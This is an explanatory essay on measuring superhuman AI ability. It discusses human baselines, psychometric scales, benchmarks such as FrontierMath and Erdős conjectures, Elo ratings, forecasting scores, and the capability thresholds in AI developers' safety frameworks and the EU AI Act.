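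Romero and colleagues deny that the method is circular, pointing out that people can use the average human foot as a unit to measure other things. This works for length because a table is three feet long whoever's foot set the unit. A level on their scale measures how rare an achievement is among people, which is meaningful even if a machine achieves it in an entirely different way. But predicting that a model at level 2 will answer other level-2 questions requires the order of difficulty to be roughly the same for the model as for people. Romero and colleagues cite evidence for this from simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. On METR's video tasks, however, human time had little connection to AI success, which is evidence that the two orders don't always match.

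### Tests made for AI alone

Sühr and colleagues argue against using human tests to measure AI traits. Psychologists choose test questions by studying how a particular group of people answers them, and they tend to discard questions that everyone gets right, because these don't distinguish between people. A model's most surprising weaknesses may be on those questions. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start from how language models behave, define traits that describe this behaviour, write questions to measure those traits and try them on many models. The resulting test is valid only if its scores predict what models do.

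Current benchmarks also fall short of this standard. MMLU, a widely used test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence.

A test designed for AI may still not work. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for language models, and the models' answers about themselves still did not match their behaviour. A test that only AI systems take also cannot show that any of them exceeds people. Supporting that claim requires either giving people the same test and checking for invariance, or limiting the claim to performance on the tasks. For example, Stockfish's victories over grandmasters show that it plays chess better than they do, and this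 claim does not require invariance because it does not infer an underlying trait.

### How the human baseline changes the result

A claim about performance still depends on which people were tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant field averaged about 70%, and leading models had reached 85 to 88% by the time Romero and colleagues wrote. The models scored above the average expert, but a tester would need the best experts' scores to call them superhuman at the task.

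The best human performance is difficult to measure. Burnell and colleagues considered testing whether a system beats the highest score in their human sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The highest score depends on who took part, and tends to rise as the sample grows. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need more scrutiny, they write, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

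Whether a model outperforms humans can also depend on how testers combine people's answers. Suppose five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% does better than each person but worse than the vote, so it could be reported as either above or below human performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims of superhuman performance on language tasks lacked adequate support. It recommended publishing each person's answers so that others could calculate the best and worst scores as well as the average.

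Time limits can favour AI systems. The reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study, gives people two minutes for 13 questions. A model that answers them all in seconds may beat people who would have solved all 13 if given ten minutes. The result would be accurate for the two-minute test but would largely reflect speed.

Tools can favour either side. Burnell and colleagues point out that a model that searches the internet during a history quiz is showing that it can search, not that it remembers. They recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools and giving people the same tools, instructions and answer format. Incentives are easier to overlook. Online workers paid a fixed fee per questionnaire have a reason to hurry, while contestants playing for a large prize will check their work. A model that beats the first group may lose to the second, even if both groups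 are equally able.

Reporting standards now call for some of these details. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI, reports should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and how their conditions differed from the AI system's. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks on this point only if its makers explain how they obtained the human score.

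### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a fair baseline would not solve the main problem, because intelligence has no single scale. They reject the common view that AI will progress from narrow ability to human level and then to superintelligence. They distinguish *familiar intelligence*, which resembles our own, from *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. They expect AI to have strange intelligence.

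They define intelligence much like Legg and Hutter, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but hold that any weighting of goals and environments into a single score is arbitrary. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, they think people seem general only because we judge by tasks that suit us. We cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea.

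Their view limits both what sceptics can infer from an AI system's strange failures and what enthusiasts can infer from its high IQ score. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, but people also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that people lack general intelligence.

Part of their case relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that human skills are largely separate. Psychologists since Spearman have found positive correlations between mental tests, which are hard to reconcile with that claim. But a general factor among people and another among AI models would not imply a single scale for both. Suppose three people score 40, 50 and 60 on a test of knowledge and 80, 90 and 100 on a test of vision, while three models score 80, 90 and 100 on knowledge and 40, 50 and 60 on vision. The two tests correlate perfectly within each group,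 but their correlation across all six test-takers is −0.71, so a general factor would be a poor guide to which test-takers do better on each test.

### The case for one universal capacity

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the opposing view intelligence realism. Realists hold that a single process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that brains and computers approximate it to different degrees. Legg and Hutter's formula reflects this idea, since it scores every agent by its success at achieving goals. Realists can also point out that larger language models improve smoothly on many different tasks, as one would expect if they were approaching a universal method.

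Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks would be more useful. Pluralists conclude that there is no best method of navigation, and so no universal standard for ranking navigators. Realists answer that ants and people are both solving the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and that the best solution depends on the terrain and the resources available. Pluralists reply that the shared problem exists only in human observers' descriptions.

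If pluralists count every way of coping with an environment as a separate intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word distinguishes nothing. The improvement seen in larger models is not decisive evidence for realism, because Thomson's theory of many small independent abilities also predicts it. Researchers can compare people with machines at particular tasks without settling this dispute, just as they can release an ant and a robot in the desert and see which gets home.

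### Adaptability in place of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would drop generality as a goal. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method works best on every problem, and argue that with limited resources a specialist will usually beat a generalist. For example, they expect that the best AI for predicting protein structures won't be the best at folding laundry.

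*Superhuman adaptable intelligence* is a proposed term for AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It would be measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Time is a ratio quantity, so it makes sense to say that one system learned bookkeeping twice as fast as another.

An overall score for adaptability would still need a list of tasks and weights, because one system may learn bookkeeping faster while another learns chess faster. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the list to tasks with "utility", but leave it to others to define the term. Testers would also have to know what a system had practised before, because a model already trained in bookkeeping would appear to learn it instantly.

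Dhar and colleagues keep generality but separate it from intelligence. They define generality as performance across many tasks, and argue that an average is not enough because two systems may both succeed 80% of the time, one failing only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They therefore recommend plotting success against difficulty, and they measure generality as the reciprocal of how widely success is spread along the difficulty axis. The plot is useful, but the measure oddly favors predictable failure over range. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond is a thousand times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 100.

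### Humanity's First Exam

Models sometimes fail on trivial tasks. *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues that Google published on 24 November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

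The researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants. They built each family around a question where a wrong answer would look absurd, and which at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When answers had to be consistently correct across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

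A system that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time if its errors are independent. People make slips too, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard of consistency. The scores show that the failures are concentrated, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, and that the best models now make few such errors. They do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers selected questions that models had gotten wrong.

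### Dominance

People who disagree about weights can still agree on some rankings. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. If the abilities have scores *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ and positive weights *w*ᵢ, the difference between the two totals is

Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ).

No term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the dominant system has the higher total whatever the weights. Dominance also needs only ordinal scales, because it depends on which system is ahead on each ability, not on how far ahead it is.

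*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
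| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, scoring higher on seven abilities and the same on three. The totals are much less secure because they depend on how the scores are weighted and averaged. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that a total can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new memories. With enough weight on memory storage, GPT-5's total would approach zero, and with enough on mathematics it would approach 100%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) examines how the total changes with the kind of average used. Under a geometric mean, both models total zero because the scores are multiplied together and both score zero on memory storage.

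An adult with 10 points on everything would dominate GPT-5 in this table, but only because the scale stops at 10. Mathematical knowledge beyond a well-educated adult's earns no extra points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current AI is far smarter than well-educated adults at some tasks, so on a scale without this ceiling neither would dominate the other.

Dominance is also rare when the list is long. If two systems are evenly matched and each ability is like a separate coin toss, one of them leads on all of three abilities a quarter of the time, but on all of ten only about once in 500. A system that falls behind on a single ability can still support a partial claim. Suppose a machine is 10 points ahead of the best people on nine abilities and 30 points behind on the tenth, all on a common interval scale. If the tenth has a share *w* of the total weight, the machine has the higher total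 when

10(1 − *w*) > 30*w*, so *w* < 0.25.

Anyone who gives the tenth ability less than a quarter of the weight should then rank the machine higher. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows exceptions, and how much they matter likewise depends on the weight they deserve.

### Two lists of abilities

Dominance doesn't require weighting abilities, but it still requires a list of them, and adding one ability to the list can end it. A language model without vision would not dominate a sighted child if the list included recognising faces. Splitting an ability into narrower ones can have the same effect. A model may be better than people at vision on average, because it identifies thousands of plant species, but worse at counting mugs.

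Burnell et al. and Hendrycks et al. each list ten abilities, but the lists differ considerably. Hendrycks et al. adapted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from correlations between human test scores. Burnell et al. also drew on neuroscience and cognitive science. They list attention, learning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, and social cognition as separate abilities. Hendrycks et al. put planning and the understanding of other minds under reasoning, and have no separate heading for metacognition. They list mathematics as its own ability, which Burnell et al. do not, and they separate vision and hearing, which Burnell et al. combine under perception.

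Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They count control of a body or robot as part of the faculty of generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares Hendrycks and colleagues' list with the 16 broad human abilities in the source for that list, and notes that the list omits six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and the sense of movement.

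These choices could decide whether a machine counts as dominating people. A system without a body might lead on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities but not on all of Burnell and colleagues', because it could not control a robot's hand. A slow but able system might lead on all of Burnell and colleagues' abilities but not on all of Hendrycks and colleagues'. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser pulses. Neither list has a separate heading for such abilities, so a machine could be far ahead of people in ways that neither comparison would record.

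## Measuring ability above the best humans

IQ scores rank people within a population, so they have no meaning beyond its most able member. A score of 200 is (200 − 100)/15 ≈ 6.67 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high, but only about 8 billion people are alive. A score of 300 would correspond to one person in 10⁴⁰.

In practice the limit comes much earlier. Suppose a publisher tries a new test on 2,000 people. The best of them will be about 3.3 standard deviations above average, an IQ of 149. To award higher scores, the publisher has to assume that the bell curve keeps its shape beyond that point, because nobody in the sample scored high enough to check.

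Other scales based on people have similar limits. On the base-10 world-population scale that Romero and colleagues proposed, a question that only one living person can answer is at level 9.9, and a question that nobody can answer has no level. On METR's time-horizon scale, a task that no person can finish has no length. To measure ability above the best humans, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on how well people do. It should also meet Chang's two conditions, which are that it fits what people already know about the new range and agrees with older measures where both work.

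### When people supply the answer key

Many AI tests compare a system's answers with those of experts. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this method fails once a system becomes better than its judges, because they may mark its best answers wrong. In 1970, researchers could have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the moves. This would have worked for decades, while the programs were weaker players. But by the late 1990s, grandmasters did not always recognise the moves that won games, so they could have given low marks to moves that were better than their own.

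Manheim also imagines a program that detects a cancer on a scan before any doctor can see it. If the doctors' readings are the answer key, the detection counts as a mistake, so the program's score falls as it improves.

Manheim's problem is worse when the program shares the experts' errors. Suppose the experts' answer key is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A program that is always right will score 90%, while one that gives the same answers as the experts, including the wrong ones, will score 100%. But if programs make mistakes unrelated to the experts', the more accurate program still scores higher. One that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. The problem is therefore most serious when a program has learned from the same experts who grade it.

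Such a program can still outperform the people it learns from. Cunningham (2023) lists noise in human answers as one reason in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. A program trained on readings by many radiologists can learn what they usually conclude without copying the mistakes one of them makes when tired. People also have tacit knowledge, which they can apply to a case in front of them but cannot put into words. A program can learn this knowledge from their answers and use it on questions they would get wrong.

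*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that experts cannot be replaced as judges. Novices may grade a medical answer by its tone or length, whereas a clinician checks whether it identifies an emergency and is no more confident than the evidence allows. The paper cites James Shanteau's 1992 conclusion that experts are most competent at tasks with verifiable standards and regular feedback. But testers can often use those standards or that feedback directly to check a claim of superhuman ability, so they have the least need for expert judges on the tasks where those judges are most reliable.

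Testers can also improve the answer key. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends accounting for how much experts agree on each answer, because neither doctors nor models can be expected to score well where the experts who wrote the key disagree. Counting only the questions on which the experts agree makes the key more reliable, but it also removes the hard cases, where a program better than the experts would have the best chance to show it.

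Experts can sometimes recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but sure that the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements. Suppose each question has five options, and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. On average, the expert will rule out a quarter of the system's wrong answers. If experts rule out 5% of all its answers, then about 20% are wrong. The system's accuracy is therefore about 80%, which may be higher than any of the experts could achieve. The estimate will be too high if experts rule out only obvious errors and the system makes subtle ones.

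### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how quickly systems can reach the top of a test, and how many errors its answer key can contain. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. The best score was about 5% when Epoch released the tier in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The tier had 41 private problems by then, so Astra missed one.

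OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions. There is no sign that this helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but many contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026, Epoch found its grader had been rejecting correct solutions from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 on one Tier 4 problem. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. Under the old version, a system that solved every problem correctly could have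 been marked wrong on many of these 19.

This is the situation Manheim described, but mathematicians could correct the answer key because they can settle a disputed answer by working through the argument. Radiologists who disagree with a program about a faint shadow have no comparable way to settle the question the same day.

A test with a corrected answer key still has a maximum score. In item response theory, a system that answers everything correctly has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score slightly better. A system that makes one mistake in 41 problems has a finite estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on a single problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this difficulty by combining many tests, including some on which systems can still score higher. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports an index score of 166 for Astra, two points more than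 Claude Fable 5.1.

The problems cover most branches of modern mathematics, and probably no individual could solve them all. Astra's score is therefore good evidence that it has a wider range than any one mathematician. But at least one person, usually the author, knew how to solve each problem, so even a perfect score could not show that a system exceeds the best specialist in every branch.

### Competition

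Chess players need no answer key, because they can find out who is better by playing. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, converts their results into ratings. If player A has a rating of *R*_A and player B has a rating of *R*_B, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A is 400 points ahead, *E* = 1/(1 + 10⁻¹) ≈ 0.91, so A should score about 91 points in 100 games. Without draws, these would be odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1.

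After each game, A's rating changes by *k*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *k* is a constant. If *k* is 10 and A is 400 points ahead, A gains 0.9 points by winning and loses 9.1 by losing. Ratings therefore rise when players score better than expected and settle when they score about as expected.

Elo's formula is a form of item response theory with an opponent in place of a question. As on Epoch's index, only differences between scores matter, so Elo ratings are comparable only among players linked by games. If two groups never play each other, a player rated 2,000 in one may be weaker than a player rated 1,500 in the other.

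Ratings can measure ability far above the best human's because programs can play each other. Suppose one program scores 91% against the world champion, a second scores 91% against the first, and a third scores 91% against the second. The third program is then rated 1,200 points above the champion and should beat the champion at odds of 1,000 to 1. Games against the champion would reveal little about the size of this gap, since a 100-game match would probably end 100–0 whether the gap was 1,200 points or 2,000. Manheim notes that games between programs show they became vastly better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after Deep Blue's victory, though a grandmaster who lost to a program might not have been able to tell how much stronger it was.

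Chess ratings satisfy both of Chang's conditions. They broadly agree with players' earlier beliefs about who was strong, and people played against programs for years while the two were fairly close in strength, which connects the human and machine parts of the scale. But the calculation of 1,000-to-1 odds assumes that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. In Go, the program that beat KataGo lost to amateurs, so a rating earned against one kind of opponent may not predict results against another.

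A rating also applies only to the game in which a player earned it, so it cannot measure general ability.

In *ACM Queue*, Huyen describes comparing the outputs of AI systems as one alternative to experts' labels. LMArena does this by turning its users' votes into ratings. But voters can pick the wrong winner, whereas in chess the rules determine who won. A system's rating also won't rise for improvements that voters can't recognise. Huyen also discusses using another AI system as the judge, but that leaves open who checks the judge.

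### Problems that nobody had solved

A mathematical proof is often much easier to check than to find, so people can verify proofs they could not have produced. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, makes verification more reliable.

AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in six months, more than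 from 1992 to 2025.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives an idea of the usual human rate. Notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them remain unresolved a century after someone proposes them. The chance of resolving one in six months is therefore

1 − 2^(−0.5/100) ≈ 0.35%,

and mathematicians would be expected to resolve about a third of one problem in a list of 100. The actual number, 32, was about 90 times as high. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate, but djbinder's figures for 1992 to 2025 also imply fewer than one resolution a year.

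Greater ability could explain this increase, but so could faster work or more attempts. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of them. Someone with a 1% chance of solving each problem who tries 4,000 will solve about 40, while someone with a 50% chance who tries ten will solve about five. Anyone who sees only the solutions may think the first person is the better mathematician.

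The mathematician Terence Tao has criticised much of the evidence from open problems for this reason. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite his complaints that developers announce successes but not failures, often do not disclose their costs, and leave unclear how much mathematicians helped. Some solutions may also already exist in the literature. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were marked as newly solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of them years earlier.

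Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark that avoids most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with Erdős that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a human who resolved it could publish in a high-level journal. Five AI models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no human help. They had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none.

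Astra also had the highest score on the ordinary mathematics problems in Tier 4, but Claude Fable 5.1 still scored 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. The Erdős conjectures are therefore much harder for AI models than Tier 4 and leave far more room to measure improvement.

Repeated attempts help to separate Astra's ability from the effect of trying many times. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and proved another in all four, which can hardly be luck. It proved two others in only one of three attempts each, so the number of attempts mattered there. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other conjectures, resolved none of them. Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures in total, using over $220,000 of computing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October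 release.

When a system solves an open problem, it does something nobody had done before, but a person might still have been able to do it. Bloom had criticised earlier claims about Erdős problems because many of the problems were obscure and could be solved with slight changes to well-known methods. The evidence is stronger when many people have tried to solve the problem. One of the five conjectures that Astra resolved dates from 1931, and Erdős and later mathematicians had worked on it without success. Astra disproved it in 27 hours for $405.

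Astra may have succeeded partly because it knows techniques from more fields than any specialist does. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". Whether success comes from wide knowledge or deeper insight does not matter for a claim about finding proofs, but it would for a claim about mathematical ability in general, which includes finding good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark does not test whether a system can find good questions.

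The autumn results support the claim that AI systems are superhuman at finding proofs for problems that people have already stated, judged by how many they resolve and how quickly. They do not measure mathematicians and models on a common scale, because nobody has given leading mathematicians the same problems, time and tools. Some results also reflect human help. In *Open Problems*, Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it rejected one solution because its authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's.

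### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions that nobody can answer today, such as whether a government will fall by June, will have an answer later, so forecasts can be scored without an expert to supply it. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe.

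*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers use such questions to compare AI with people. The forecasting site Metaculus has AI systems compete on about 300 questions. It then combines the best systems' forecasts and compares them with those of groups of about ten expert forecasters on about 100 questions. As with majority votes, combining the experts' forecasts makes this a demanding human baseline. In this literature, "superforecaster-level" means as good as the top experts or such a group, so a superhuman system would have to do better.

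A hundred questions may be too few to detect a modest advantage. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening. An AI system forecasts 80% for each, and the experts forecast 70%. The system gets the better total score only if more than 75 of the events happen, so about 13% of the time it will fail to beat the experts even though its forecasts are better. Testers would need about 250 questions for the system's expected lead to be twice the standard error, and more if the events were related.

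The same method can correct the answer key in Manheim's cancer example. Suppose doctors find no cancer on 1,000 scans, but ten of the patients are diagnosed with it within a year. A program flagged 20 of the scans, including eight of those ten. All 20 count as false alarms under the doctors' key, but the later diagnoses show that eight were cancers the doctors had missed and 12 were false alarms. Where the doctors' readings are reliable, the two keys will match, so scoring by outcomes extends the older measure without discarding it.

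But someone has to follow up the patients, and Manheim thinks this is unlikely. Also, if doctors act on a warning and prevent the cancer, the warning will be recorded as a false alarm. Testers can avoid this problem by running the program on old scans from patients whose later history they know. They cannot do the same with old forecasting questions if the answers may be in the model's training data, so they have to wait for new events.

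### Where a measured claim is possible

Chess currently supports the most complete claim of superhuman ability, because programs beat the best humans and ratings estimate by how much. Anyone making a similar claim about Go has to specify whether the opponents may search for the program's weaknesses. AI systems are also superhuman at proving stated theorems, but only in speed and number of results. Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty in bits might eventually provide a scale for other kinds of problem, but so far only AI systems have taken the new test.

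Driving has a good outcome measure, accidents per mile, which is a ratio scale. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe already, but notes that speed limits prevent us from seeing whether they could also drive safely much faster than people. We can compare their safety on today's roads without knowing the limits of their driving ability. In contest programming, AI systems have reached perfect scores on the hardest tests that people take, so those tests can't show how far ahead of people they are.

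Superhuman ability can be measured in forecasting and diagnosis when enough outcomes are known and the best people have judged the same cases. A high score against doctors' labels alone is not enough to show it.

No comparable measure exists for much of the work people most want to know about. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* contrasts chess with persuasion, where success in a study may not carry over to ordinary life, and notes that remote work needs many "soft skills" that are hard to measure. A tester could count how many people change their minds, but the result would depend on the audience, the subject and what counts as a lasting change.

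Superhuman ability to choose medical treatments is hard to measure for another reason. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will probably refuse to prescribe it. Even if the system is right, there will be no patient outcomes to show it unless researchers have enough independent evidence to justify a trial.

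## What capability thresholds in safety frameworks require

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and governments which models to regulate, before researchers agree on a scale of intelligence. Many use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

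### What the thresholds name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps people make weapons. The table gives Anthropic's thresholds from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from April 2026. "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI.

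| Developer | Automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | AI can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
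| OpenAI | *High*: AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. *Critical*: AI amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 | *High*: AI gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. *Critical*: AI lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help |
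| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", or the model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at about the same cost | AI gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", which adds expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these thresholds refers to intelligence. They specify a job, an amount of help or a rate of progress, so a company can apply them without deciding whether its model is more intelligent than a person. OpenAI's threshold of a superhuman research scientist comes closest to measuring intelligence, but it concerns a single occupation.

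A threshold based on help also needs a baseline to measure that help against. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon uses a world with only the best AI of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's baseline has no generative AI. If the baseline moved forward with every release, each new model might add only a little to the one before it, and a long series of small additions might never count as significant help.

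Reaching a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical threshold requires safeguards during development too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

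The EU's AI Act starts from computing power. Under the Act, a general-purpose model presumably has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, to train it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

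6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would be above it. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Computing power is a ratio quantity, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. The Act allows for this by letting a developer argue that a model above the threshold lacks the capabilities in question, and by letting the European Commission designate a model below it, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on these legal limits on computing power, but its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's own thresholds, does not.

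### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for the speed of progress looks precise but can be difficult to apply. Its policy defines "double the rate of progress" as one year bringing as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate of progress has doubled if one year brings an 81-fold gain.

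The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

Comparing two rates of progress requires a scale on which differences are meaningful. METR's public estimate used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose such an index rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, so the rate of progress doubles. On an equally accurate version of the index, the second rise could be 15 points, and the rate would increase by a factor of only 1.5. Whether a model developer has crossed the threshold can therefore depend on the choice of scale.

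In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

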